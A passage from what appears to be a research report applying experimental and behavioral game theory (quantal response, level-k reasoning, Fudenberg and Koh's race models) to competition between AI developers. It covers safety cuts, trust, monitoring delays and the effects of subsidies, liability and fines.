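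People who play only once show the same pattern. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) let participants claim between 180 and 300. With a reward of 5, about 80 percent claimed between 290 and 300, according to *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. With a reward of 180, about 80 percent claimed the minimum.

Experts don't necessarily play the equilibrium. The same paper mentions a version for game theorists in which 38 of 45 claimed between 90 and 100, close to the maximum. They may well have understood the equilibrium and expected others to ignore it. In an online version with a reward of 10 cents, a Nobel-winning economist kept claims near 130 cents and earned about 25 percent less than a law student who faced the same opposing claims.

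Logit noise explains why the reward matters. Holt works through an example with claims from 80 to 200 cents in steps of ten, a reward of 10 cents and a precision of λ = 0.1, with payoffs in cents. A player who expects a claim of 80 loses only 10 cents by claiming more, so noisy replies to that belief average 133. Players who expect those replies average 166, and the process settles at 178, close to what participants claimed. With a reward of 50 cents, the same calculation leads to the minimum claim, because claiming too much now risks a much larger loss. Capra and colleagues estimated a similar precision from their data, about 0.12.

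Ordinary quantal response does less well at explaining exactly which numbers people choose. Tong (2020), in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics*, describes an experiment run with David Freeman in which 60 people played 30 traveler's dilemmas, with a range of allowed claims that varied between rounds, without learning the results. About 21 percent of claims were exactly at the maximum, even though a claim just below it would have earned more. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, extend the theory by adding a bonus to options that stand out. In an AI race, a published safety standard or a rival's last release might stand out in this way.

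Tong and Freeman mainly wanted to find out where people start their reasoning. They classified a third of the participants, 20 people, as reasoning a limited number of steps. Of these, 11 started from the maximum claim, 8 from the middle of the range and 1 from random choice. If the maximum corresponds to full safety, this favours the first row of the level-k table over the second. But another 27 percent of participants usually claimed the minimum. If developers resembled the participants as a whole, 47 percent of two-team races would include at least one team that usually chose the minimum, and in the model that team would usually win and determine the danger.

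### Which races resemble a small reward

The experiments suggest that players stop undercutting early when they gain little from it. In Capra's game, a player facing a claim of 200 cents can raise their payoff from 200 cents to 204 by claiming 199 if the reward is 5 cents (a 2 percent gain), or to 279 if it is 80 cents (a 40 percent gain). In the race at μ = 0.2 and e = 1, a developer facing a fully safe rival can raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.82, or by about 65 percent, by playing its best reply. The comparison is rough, but this race looks more like the games in which claims fell to the minimum than those in which they stayed high.

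In a race with less enmity, at e = 0.2, a team values a rival's success at 0.8, and the equilibrium safety level is 0.50. But a team facing a fully safe rival can raise its expected payoff only from 0.90 to 0.91 by cutting safety. Starting from full safety, levels 1 to 3 make small cuts, choosing 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90, as calculated here. Two level-3 teams would have a 10 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium.

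Nash equilibrium is therefore most likely to overstate the danger when the teams are only mildly hostile and start from high safety standards. Bitter rivals gain much more from their first few cuts to safety, and a forecast that they will stop early depends heavily on the assumption that they think only a few steps ahead.

Rivals may not be equally hostile, and some evidence suggests that a player responds mainly to its own incentive. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied the two players' rewards separately. Changing a player's own reward accounted for the whole effect of changing both. But when a player's own reward was small, raising only the other player's reward also lowered claims.

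### What happens when the race repeats

One objection is that laboratories release one model after another, so they would learn to keep lowering their safety levels even if none of them thought many steps ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium in much this way. Each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others, which produces a ratchet effect over a long race.

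The level-k table shows how quickly such a process could work. Suppose both teams begin fully safe and each then best-responds to its rival's safety level from the previous round. At e = 1, their safety follows the same path as the levels in the table, falling to 0.57 after three rounds, 0.35 after five and 0.17 after eight. Teams that never think more than one step ahead would still end up close to the Nash equilibrium.

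Experiments with large rewards support this. In *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) had students play the traveler's dilemma with claims between 3 and 8 euros and a reward of 3 euros. Average claims fell to the minimum within ten rounds. In the later rounds, the players who still claimed more were mainly those who had done badly on a quiz about the game.

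Claims fell more slowly when students played the same game for losses. These students received 11 euros at the start and then had to pay money back, which left the final payoffs the same as in the game for gains. In the last round of a five-round experiment, their average claim was equivalent to 4.96 euros, compared with 3.51 for students who played for gains. Ispano and Schwardmann attribute the gap to a greater willingness to take risks and more mistakes in strategic reasoning. Developers who think mainly about avoiding a catastrophe might likewise undercut each other more slowly at first, though both groups of students eventually reached the minimum.

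When the reward is small, repetition doesn't have this effect. In Capra's game, claims at rewards of 5 and 10 cents were slightly higher after ten rounds of practice than before. Holt describes a classroom game with a reward of 10 cents in which one pair of students opened with the equilibrium claim of 80. After seeing the other side claim 195, they raised their own claim to 98 in the next round and reached 120 by the tenth. They had learned what other people were claiming, and the equilibrium claim was a poor reply to it.

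Participants in these experiments got new partners from round to round so that nobody could build a reputation or punish a particular opponent, whereas leading AI laboratories face the same few rivals for years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when the firms care more about the future. Repeated competition between the same rivals can therefore support high safety as well as erode it.

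Learning also requires feedback. A player in the traveler's dilemma sees the other player's claim after every round and knows what a different choice would have earned. An AI lab sees its rival's products but usually much less of the testing behind them. It may wrongly conclude that a more capable rival has cut its precautions, and cut its own in response.

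## Doubt about whether the rival is rational

A developer that cannot see inside a rival's laboratory may also doubt that the rival will ever act sensibly. In *Racing to Ruin*, the published AI race model closest to quantal response and level-k, each firm chooses without error but suspects that its rival might never stop racing, whatever the danger. That suspicion alone can make two rational firms race until disaster.

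### A race in which stopping is final

Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning from what they have built.

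The hazard, h, is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh write it as λ, but this report already uses λ for precision.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its future profits with the added risk of losing them all. If its rival stayed put, continuing would be worthwhile as long as the percentage gain exceeded that risk. When the two firms are level, this comparison gives a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival would stay put. Such a firm overestimates the benefit of continuing, because a real rival would also advance and take back some of the gains.

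In one of their examples, better technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 with market share held fixed, and taking share from an equally advanced rival adds 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The ceiling is a technology level of about 3.5, where the hazard reaches 0.8. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, the ceiling would be about 1.0, where the hazard reaches 0.3. Both levels are calculated here from their formula.

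Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go past the ceiling in equilibrium if each sees immediately when the other stops and it is common knowledge that both are rational. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because the hazard is now at least as large as what it could gain by continuing alone. The first firm then faces no further risk. Continuing would be worth less to it than this even if the rival stayed stopped, and less still if the rival kept advancing, so neither firm continues.

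The argument also works only if stopping is permanent. If a firm could resume, its rival could threaten to resume too, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at a rate of ω per unit of time, so the average delay is 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example has a discount rate of r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of h = 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β = 0.25. If time is measured in years, a race that continues has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within a year.

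These numbers violate the stated condition for this type of race, r > α − β, but the hazard is high enough to keep every payoff finite. Since h is greater than α, a firm that knows its rival has stopped always wants to stop too.

The table gives the value of each course of play as a multiple of current annual profit, for an average delay of two years (ω = 0.5). A stream of profits that shrinks at a combined rate of x is worth 1/x. For example, when both firms race, the discount rate and the hazard add up to 1.1 a year and profits grow at α − β = 0.25, so the combined rate is 0.85.

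| Course of play | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10.00 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + h − α + β) | 1.18 |
| Stop beside a rival that never stops | 1/(r + h + β) | 0.74 |
| Stop first; the rival stops when it notices | 0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + r + h + β) | 3.24 |
| Race until noticing that the rival has already stopped | (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + h − α)) | 5.45 |

In this coordination race, stopping is best if the rival stops (a payoff of 10 against at most 5.45), and racing is best if the rival never stops (1.18 against 0.74).

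When firms fully trust each other to be rational, stopping first is worthwhile at this delay, because it is worth 3.24 and racing is worth 1.18. It is still dangerous, since with a hazard of 1 and news arriving at a rate of 0.5, disaster strikes before the rival notices two times out of three. If the average delay is longer than 15 years (ω below 1/15), stopping first is worth less than racing, and both firms racing forever becomes an equilibrium even when neither doubts the other's rationality. At shorter delays, every equilibrium between trusting firms ends with both stopping, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

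### Two trust thresholds

In this version of the model, each firm is rational with probability p and is otherwise a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy" and take the idea from a 1982 model by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in which a firm's rivals are unsure whether it is rational. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

Rational firms could all plan to stop at the same moment. A firm considering this plan might be tempted to race on and stop only when it has proof that the rival stopped. At a two-year delay, the two choices are worth:

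- stopping as planned: 10p + 0.74(1 − p)
- waiting for proof: 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p).

Stopping is better by 4.55 if the rival is rational and worse by 0.44 if it isn't. The firm is therefore willing to stop if the odds that its rival is rational, p/(1 − p), are at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096, which is a probability of 8.7 percent.

A firm needs more trust to stop first if it doesn't expect its rival to stop at the same time. Stopping first is worth 3.24p + 0.74(1 − p), compared with 1.18 from racing forever. For stopping first to be worth at least as much as racing, the odds p/(1 − p) must be at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17.4 percent.

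The two thresholds create three zones:

- Below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium has both firms racing until disaster.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, there is one equilibrium where rational firms stop immediately and another where nobody ever stops.
- Above 17.4 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that expected it would gain by stopping first. Some equilibria still leave a chance that two rational firms both hold out forever, but that chance is at most the square of 0.21 divided by the odds.

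The bound in the highest zone falls quickly, from 40 percent if each firm has a 25 percent chance of being rational to 4 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. This is because both firms have to hold out. A rational firm that is still racing will respond if its rival stops, so if one firm is likely to be holding out, the other does better by stopping first.

The small amount of trust required is less encouraging than it may seem, because the model assumes that firms' doubts are accurate. When p is 17.4 percent, both firms are rational in only 3 percent of races. In the rest, at least one firm never stops, so disaster is certain whatever a rational rival does. Which equilibrium rational firms play matters much more if their doubts are exaggerated. Two rational firms that each give the other a 5 percent chance of being rational would race until disaster. At 10 percent, stopping together and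 racing forever would both be equilibria.

The thresholds are also low because the hazard is very high, which makes racing worth very little compared with stopping together. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would stop first only if it thought its rival was at least 38 percent likely to be rational, and the plan to stop together would require that likelihood to be at least 45 percent. These figures are calculated here from the published formulas.

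The assumption that the risk comes from developing the technology, and ends when development does, matters even more. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the danger persists at the highest level of technology reached. A firm then stops only if further development would make the hazard grow fast enough, so a constant hazard, however severe, never makes a firm stop. With the numbers used here, both firms in that version would race forever even if they trusted each other completely.

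### Why faster news can destroy restraint and then restore it

Faster news has opposite effects on the two thresholds. It makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival follows sooner, but it weakens the plan to stop together because waiting for proof becomes less harmful. If the average delay falls from two years to one, the payoff from waiting when the rival has already stopped rises from 5.45 to 6.9.

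The table shows both thresholds at different delays. The percentages are probabilities that the rival is rational, calculated here from the published formulas.

| Average delay (years) | Stopping together is an equilibrium from | Racing forever is an equilibrium up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 68% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Suppose a firm thinks its rival is rational with a probability of 8.3 percent (odds of 0.09). If the average monitoring delay is four years, the firm is willing to stop at an agreed moment, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If better monitoring cuts the delay to less than 2.3 years, the firm would rather wait to see whether its rival stops. A rational rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops, and racing forever is the only equilibrium. This remains true until the delay falls below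 about seven months. News of a stop then arrives soon enough for a firm to gain by stopping first, even though its rival is probably not rational.

A weaker kind of restraint returns when delays are short. The plan to stop together still fails at these odds, so one firm has to stop first and hope that the other follows. Two rational firms may still race forever in up to 90 percent of cases when the average delay is six months, and in up to 30 percent when detection is instant. More trust lowers these limits, so monitoring can't fully replace trust. If the probability of a rational rival is below 4.7 percent, racing forever is the only equilibrium even with instant detection.

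### How this differs from level-k reasoning

A type that never stops closely resembles a level-0 player, since both follow a fixed rule. But a level-1 player is certain that its rival is level-0, whereas a rational firm in this model thinks its rival may be as rational as itself. The model is therefore closer to Levin and Zhang's alternative to level-k, which allows for the same possibility.

Applying level-k reasoning to this race takes an extra step, because the firms act over time and may see each other stop. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) points out that the standard versions of level-k and cognitive hierarchy apply only to games in which everyone moves at once. Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, extend level-k reasoning to games played in sequence. In their model, each player assumes that a rival reasons at the highest level that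 is below the player's own and consistent with what the player has seen so far.

Suppose first that level-0 firms stop immediately. A level-1 firm expects its rival to have stopped already, so it stops too and earns 10. Firms at every higher level do the same, however long news is delayed.

If level-0 firms never stop, a level-1 firm races, because racing gives it 1.18 and stopping gives it 0.74. In a coordination race where firms choose once, every higher level would then race too. Here, however, a level-1 firm that unexpectedly learned its rival had stopped would also stop, because stopping is the better choice against any rival that has stopped. A level-2 firm therefore stops at once, since stopping first gives it 3.24 instead of 1.18. A level-3 firm expects this and also stops, as does every level above it.

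Two level-1 firms thus race until disaster, while two level-2 firms stop immediately. All levels race only if either the average delay is longer than 15 years, so that stopping first is no longer worthwhile, or level-1 firms ignore the news of a stop. The second possibility depends on how the modeller describes the game. If each firm chooses a complete plan in advance, a level-1 firm expects to lose nothing by planning to ignore the news, since it is certain the news will never come. If it decides again when the news arrives, it stops.

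Cognitive hierarchy has a similar sensitivity. Lin uses a version for sequential games, in which players revise their beliefs about each other's levels during play. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, this version can give different predictions for two games that are strategically equivalent but offer different sets of actions at each step.

Cognitive hierarchy can also compare the harm from shallow reasoning with the harm from irrational rivals. With an average level of τ = 1.5 and a level-0 that never stops, 22 percent of firms never stop, 33 percent race until they hear that their rival has stopped, and the rest stop at once. A level-2 firm stops first if it sees more than a 17.4 percent chance that its rival is level-1, and here it puts that chance at 60 percent. At a two-year delay, about 71 percent of races end in disaster. If everyone above level-0 were fully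 rational and stopped immediately, 40 percent would, all because of the firms that never stop. The difference comes from level-1 firms, which race because they underestimate their rivals. All the level-k and cognitive hierarchy figures for this race are this report's own calculations.

### How it differs from quantal response

Under quantal response, players make mistakes themselves, and they make fewer when mistakes would lower their payoffs more. The type that never stops, by contrast, behaves the same way whatever the size of the hazard, and a rational firm never acts like it by accident.

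Because stopping is final, occasional errors would also have a different effect from permanent stubbornness. A firm that continues by mistake can stop the next day, but a firm that stops by mistake cannot restart. If two rational firms in the lowest trust zone each stopped by accident at a rate of 0.1 per year, and otherwise stopped only on learning that the other had, they would avoid disaster about 6 percent of the time instead of never, as calculated here with news taking two years on average. Accidental stops help slightly in this race because neither firm dares to stop first on purpose, but each will follow once it learns that the other has stopped.

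Quantal response comes closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model when it is read as the result of private reasons. A founder with a strong and lasting private reason to continue would behave like the type that never stops, and a rival could not tell in advance whether it faced such a founder. The founder need not be irrational. In the numerical example, a firm that believed the hazard to be below 0.5 would go on developing even after its rival had stopped, because it would expect its profits to grow faster than the risk. An honest disagreement about the danger could therefore produce the same distrust as doubt about a rival's rationality.

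### Racing and pacing when firms can change speed

Real laboratories can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to one at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Two firms can therefore avoid all risk by both moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Both firms are rational and each knows the other is, so if they have trouble reaching a safe outcome, it is because the game has more than one equilibrium.

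Two comparisons explain why racing and pacing are both equilibria in a middle range of hazard. The first applies to two firms that are level with each other and with safety research. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. When the hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the risk, and either firm would abandon a plan to pace.

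A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival, because it loses (1 − g)α in growth while the rival's progress continues to hurt it. When the hazard is below this higher cutoff, neither firm gains by slowing down alone, so mutual racing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is better for both firms, but neither can bring it about by itself. This range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows when rivals do more damage to each other's profits.

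In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises as technology gets further ahead of safety research, so they summarise it by the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. This effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range between the cutoffs. If the hazard were constant at 0.9, speeding up safety research from g = 0.5 to g = 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

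Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model too. If a firm's new technology stays hidden for a fixed time before release, the firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. With a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing only if this lag is at most 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit is 0.20 (both calculated here from the published condition). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag. Because these firms have no irrational rival to guard against, earlier disclosure never undermines pacing here, although it can in their model with distrust.

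### What would decide between racing and pacing

The theory does not predict which equilibrium two firms in the middle range will reach. In the paper's main example, this determines whether the leader gains by slowing down. The leader is ahead by 0.1, the distance a racing firm covers in a tenth of a unit of time. It is level with safety research and can pace while its rival catches up. Racing throughout is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.3699 (calculated here from the paper's formula) if the rival paces after catching up, but 0.3396 if the rival races on.

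The leader therefore loses little by slowing down if the rival keeps racing, and gains much more if the rival cooperates. The leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace. The rival's decision is easier once it has caught up, because it can offer to pace and resume racing as soon as it sees the leader pull ahead.

A leader with a larger lead needs to be more confident in its rival to slow down. By the same calculation, a leader that is 0.2 ahead needs to be 48 percent sure that its rival will pace, and one more than about 0.29 ahead will not slow down even if it is certain. A leader that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race should slow down only if its lead is less than about 0.20. Risk dominance rests on this comparison, but it considers only two strategies, and firms that can choose any speed at any time have many more.

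A modeller could use noisy choice or level-k reasoning to select an equilibrium, but only with further assumptions. For noisy choice, the modeller would have to specify which strategies the firms consider, how often they reconsider, and whether an error lasts for a moment or for the whole race. For level-k, the modeller would need a starting assumption about how a non-strategic laboratory behaves when it is ahead, behind or tied.

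Errors would also create differences between strategies that lead to the same outcome in equilibrium. Two firms that never err would pace safely under either of two versions of pacing. In the first, a firm that gets ahead by mistake can often pause until its rival catches up, and then both go on pacing. In the second, any departure from the agreed speed, even a mistaken one, makes both firms race forever.

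## When a policy's predicted effect changes sign

A government that wants a safer race might pay a developer to take precautions. In a game of chicken, Nash equilibrium and quantal response can give different predictions about which developer the payment makes safer.

### Paying one developer to be careful

In the chicken example, a Safe developer earns 3 if its rival is Safe and 1 if its rival races, while a racing developer earns 4.5 or 0 in the same two cases. Suppose a government pays developer A an extra 0.5 for choosing Safe and pays developer B nothing. If B is Safe with probability b, A now expects 1.5 + 2b from being Safe and 4.5b from racing. These are equal at b = 0.6, up from 0.4 before the payment. B's payoffs haven't changed, so B is still indifferent only when A is Safe with probability 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the payment to A therefore raises B's probability of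 choosing Safe and leaves A's unchanged.

Now suppose both developers have a precision of λ = 1, so that when one option is worth 1 more than the other, they pick it about 73 percent of the time. Without the payment, each plays Safe 46 percent of the time. If B kept to that rate, the payment would raise A's rate to 59 percent. But racing is most profitable against a Safe rival, so B would cut its rate to 39 percent in response, which would make Safe more attractive to A. These adjustments end with A playing Safe 65 percent of the time and B 35 percent.

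| Theory | A is Safe | B is Safe | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 40% → 40% | 40% → 60% | 36% → 24% |
| Logit, λ = 0.5 | 48% → 55% | 48% → 45% | 27% → 25% |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 46% → 65% | 46% → 35% | 29% → 23% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 41% → 89% | 41% → 11% | 35% → 10% |

The figures for chicken in this section are this report's own calculations from the illustrative payoffs. Level-k reasoning predicts changes in the same directions as quantal response. Against a rival who chooses at random, a level-1 A now earns 2.5 from being Safe and 2.25 from racing, so it switches to Safe. A level-1 B still races. At every higher level, A expects B to race and stays Safe, while B expects A to be Safe and races.

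The chance that A and B both race falls in every row, so a government that fears only that outcome could ignore the disagreement between the theories. The disagreement matters more if B has the more dangerous technology, or if A is a domestic laboratory and B is a foreign one that the government can't pay. In those cases, Nash equilibrium predicts an indirect benefit where the other theories predict harm.

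### Why a player's own payoff matters

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between its options. A's probability of choosing Safe therefore depends on B's payoffs, not A's own. Under quantal response, A becomes more likely to choose Safe whenever its expected payoff from Safe rises.

Experimenters have tested this difference with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In a version that Jack Ochs studied in 1995, one player chose Up or Down and the other chose Left or Right. The first earned X for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. The second earned 1 whenever the first earned nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses Up half the time whether X is 1, 4 or 9. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized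 Matching Pennies Games*, report that people chose Up more often when X was higher, which they call an own-payoff effect. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reports that when X was 4, players chose Up 53 percent of the time in the first 16 rounds, 57 percent in the next 16, 61 percent in the 16 after that and 46 percent in the last four.

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber ran similar games for *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (2000). In three of the games, the first player's larger prize was nine times the smaller one. The share choosing Up was between 57 and 69 percent in all 14 sessions of these games and averaged 62 percent. In a fourth game, where the larger prize was four times the smaller one, the shares in two sessions were 46 and 64 percent. Nash equilibrium predicts 50 percent in all four games. The effect was far stronger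 in Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiments, where 96 percent of participants chose the option that offered a top prize eight times the base prize. Nash equilibrium again predicts 50 percent.

Language models show the effect too. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models the same kind of game, with hypothetical payoffs. When allowed to reason before answering, they chose the option with the eightfold prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In many of the replies Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single choice. Giving the models a random number generator brought play close to equilibrium for two that used it in most decisions, but one model usually didn't use it when the prize was large.

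These games test only half of the reversal in the chicken example. They support the prediction that A responds to its own payment. But in matching pennies, Nash equilibrium and quantal response make the same prediction about which way the other player moves, so the experiments can't show that B would become less safe. That prediction depends on B noticing that A has become safer and taking advantage of it.

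### Where quantal response misjudges the effect

Quantal response predicts the direction of own-payoff effects better than their size. It predicts a 62 percent share of Up choices when fitted to the first 16 rounds of Ochs's game at X = 4, but the actual share was 53 percent. Turocy's estimates of λ also vary between blocks of rounds, from values between 1.6 and 3.3 for the first three blocks to an effectively infinite value for the last four rounds, when the share of Up choices fell below one half.

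In the game where 96 percent of people chose the high-prize option, the error goes the other way. If both players have the same λ and care only about expected money, that share never exceeds about 85 percent in the logit equilibrium, by this report's calculation. Kovach and Tserenjigmid use the symmetric and asymmetric versions of this game to illustrate how a single set of error parameters can fit poorly when play is close to Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in a similar one.

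Risk aversion explains part of the problem. Goeree and colleagues (2002) describe a game in which each player chose between a safe option paying 160 or 200 cents and a risky one paying 10 or 370. If players are risk-neutral, the second player chooses the risky option at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium. In the experiment, second players chose it 35 percent of the time overall and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. Adding risk aversion to the model brought its predictions close to the data, and three separate sets of experiments gave almost the same estimate of how risk-averse people were. At that estimate, a payoff nine times as large feels only about three and a half times as valuable, which helps explain why large prizes affected people's choices less than the model without risk aversion predicted.

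Risk aversion would change the size of the subsidy's effects but not their direction. A payment for being Safe still makes Safe more attractive to A whatever B does, and a safer A still makes racing more attractive to B. The exact move from 46 to 65 percent is much less certain than these directions.

### Fines and inspections

Inspections have the same structure as matching pennies, because an inspector wants to visit when a developer is cutting corners and the developer wants to cut corners when nobody visits. Suppose a developer that cuts corners gains 1 if no inspector comes and loses 1 to a fine if one does. An inspection costs the regulator 1 and is worth 2 if it uncovers a violation. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the developer cuts corners half the time and the regulator inspects half the time.

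If the fine rises to 4, the mixed Nash equilibrium predicts no fall in violations. The regulator needs to inspect only 20 percent of the time to keep the developer indifferent, and the developer still cuts corners half the time because the regulator's payoffs have not changed. In the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, violations fall from 50 to 28 percent and inspections from 50 to 39 percent. These payoffs are again made up, but they show how a regulator who relied on the Nash equilibrium could wrongly dismiss higher fines as useless.

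### Does anyone expect a mixed equilibrium?

A critic could reply that the reversal only shows that the mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast. When A is indifferent, it has no reason to be Safe exactly 40 percent of the time. The forecast also changes strangely as the payment grows. If A receives 1.4 for being Safe, B is Safe 96 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium. If A receives 1.6, Safe is A's better choice whatever B does, so B always races.

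Some experiments support the critic. Goeree and García-Pola describe a game with three options in which the mixed equilibrium makes sense only if players' beliefs lie exactly on a thin curve. Participants' average beliefs and choices did not match the equilibrium, which Goeree and García-Pola call empirically irrelevant. In defence of mixed equilibria, Foster cites studies in which tennis players and football penalty takers came closer to the equilibrium mix than participants in laboratory experiments do. But these professionals face the same situation repeatedly, against opponents who benefit from spotting a pattern, whereas an AI laboratory rarely decides whether to abandon its precautions.

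Two laboratories that know each other could also settle on one of the two pure equilibria, in which one races and the other is Safe. As Goeree and García-Pola point out, participants who meet a stranger in every round can hardly coordinate on such an outcome, but established rivals might. The payment of 0.5 leaves both pure equilibria in place, so in that case Nash equilibrium predicts that the payment changes nobody's behaviour. The contrast is then between no effect and whatever effect noisy choice produces, rather than between two opposite effects on B.

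That effect depends heavily on the precision λ. Suppose A is the developer that races. At λ = 4, the payment raises A's probability of choosing Safe from 0.3 to 2.2 percent and lowers B's from 98.1 to 97.8 percent, which is close to the Nash answer. At λ = 2, the same modest payment to one developer eliminates the equilibrium in which A usually races, and A and B swap roles. A's probability of choosing Safe rises from 12 to 94 percent, and B's falls from 80 to 6 percent.

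The swap can outlast the payment if the developers adjust gradually. After the payment ends, A still chooses Safe about 80 percent of the time and B about 12 percent, because these rates are also an equilibrium at λ = 2 without the payment. This is another case of the hysteresis that Yang and colleagues suggest using deliberately.

### Policies that need not select an equilibrium

In the two-company race, higher liability always makes Safe more attractive relative to Unsafe, so the direction of its effect is clearer than whether it has any effect. The table starts from a maximum risk of p = 0.6 and compares liability with a payment to each company that stays Safe throughout. The percentages show how often each company chooses Safe, and the last two columns give the choice of companies at every reasoning level above zero. All figures are calculated here from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs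 for companies that commit to one policy.

| Policy | Nash equilibria (both companies) | Logit, λ = 0.03 | Logit, λ = 0.4, starting Unsafe | Level-k, random level-0 | Level-k, Unsafe level-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe; Unsafe | 44% | 0.02% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Liability raises p to 0.70 | Safe; Unsafe | 54% | 0.3% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Payment of 6 points | Safe; Unsafe | 50% | 0.2% | Safe | Unsafe |
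| Liability raises p to 0.95 | Safe | 78% | Nearly 100% | Safe | Safe |
| Payment of 22 points | Safe | 65% | Nearly 100% | Safe | Safe |

Raising p to 0.70 leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, as does any increase within the range 0.515 to 0.921. But it moves the race past p = 0.660, where the path from random choice switches from Unsafe to Safe. A regulator who trusts that path would expect behaviour to change completely, while one who thinks the companies have already settled into mutual Unsafe would expect almost no change. If level-0 companies are always Safe, liability has no effect because every higher level was already Safe at p = 0.6. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose Unsafe about as often at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.6, although they could respond to each other in every round.

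The payment of 6 points works in the same way as the smaller increase in liability. It lowers the probability of Safe in the mixed equilibrium from 68 to 49 percent. In a coordination race, this figure is better read as a tipping point than as a measure of safety. The drop means that companies need less confidence in each other before Safe becomes worthwhile.

The effects of policies that favor one equilibrium over another therefore depend on the companies' history and on what they expect of each other. Better monitoring can have the same weakness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news that a rival had stopped destroyed restraint, and still faster news restored it.

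In chicken, the sign of a policy's effect can depend on how far ahead the developers think. Suppose the government pays each developer 0.5 for being Safe. Level-1 developers switch from racing to Safe, so two of them no longer collide. Level-2 developers now expect a Safe rival and switch from Safe to racing, so two of them do collide. Across the population, the share choosing Safe still rises from 41 to 59 percent in the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, but a government dealing with just two developers can't assume they will behave like the average.

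A policy avoids these problems if it makes Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. Every level from 1 upwards then chooses Safe, regardless of how level-0 behaves. Under any quantal response rule that satisfies the monotonicity condition of Goeree and colleagues, each company chooses Safe more than half the time, provided its choices respond to payoffs at all. Compliance may still be far from complete, as with the 65 percent at λ = 0.03.

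This robustness requires much larger payments. At p = 0.6, a payment of just under 6 points changes which equilibrium the path from random choice selects, but making Safe better against every rival takes about 22 points, more than a fifth of the prize. In chicken, the government would have to pay each developer more than 1.5 instead of 0.5. If it paid only A that much, A would reliably be Safe, but under every theory considered here, B would race more than if A were Safe less often.

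The required payment also depends on which other strategies the companies can use. Against a company that always plays Safe, opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival earns 101.8 points, while always playing Safe earns 59. To make Always Safe the better choice here too, a payment for an entirely safe record would have to be about 43 points instead of 22. A smaller payment for precautions in the first round alone could discourage the unsafe opening, but a company that delayed its unsafe round might still collect the payment and win the race.

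## People and language models playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the company race for money, and another group later had language models play it. None of the players was an AI developer, but their choices show how well quantal response and level-k describe actual play.

### The experiment with people

Each participant ran a company in one race against one other person, under the rules described earlier. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choices, earnings, positions and accumulated risk. The groups differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The main analysis covers 338 people.

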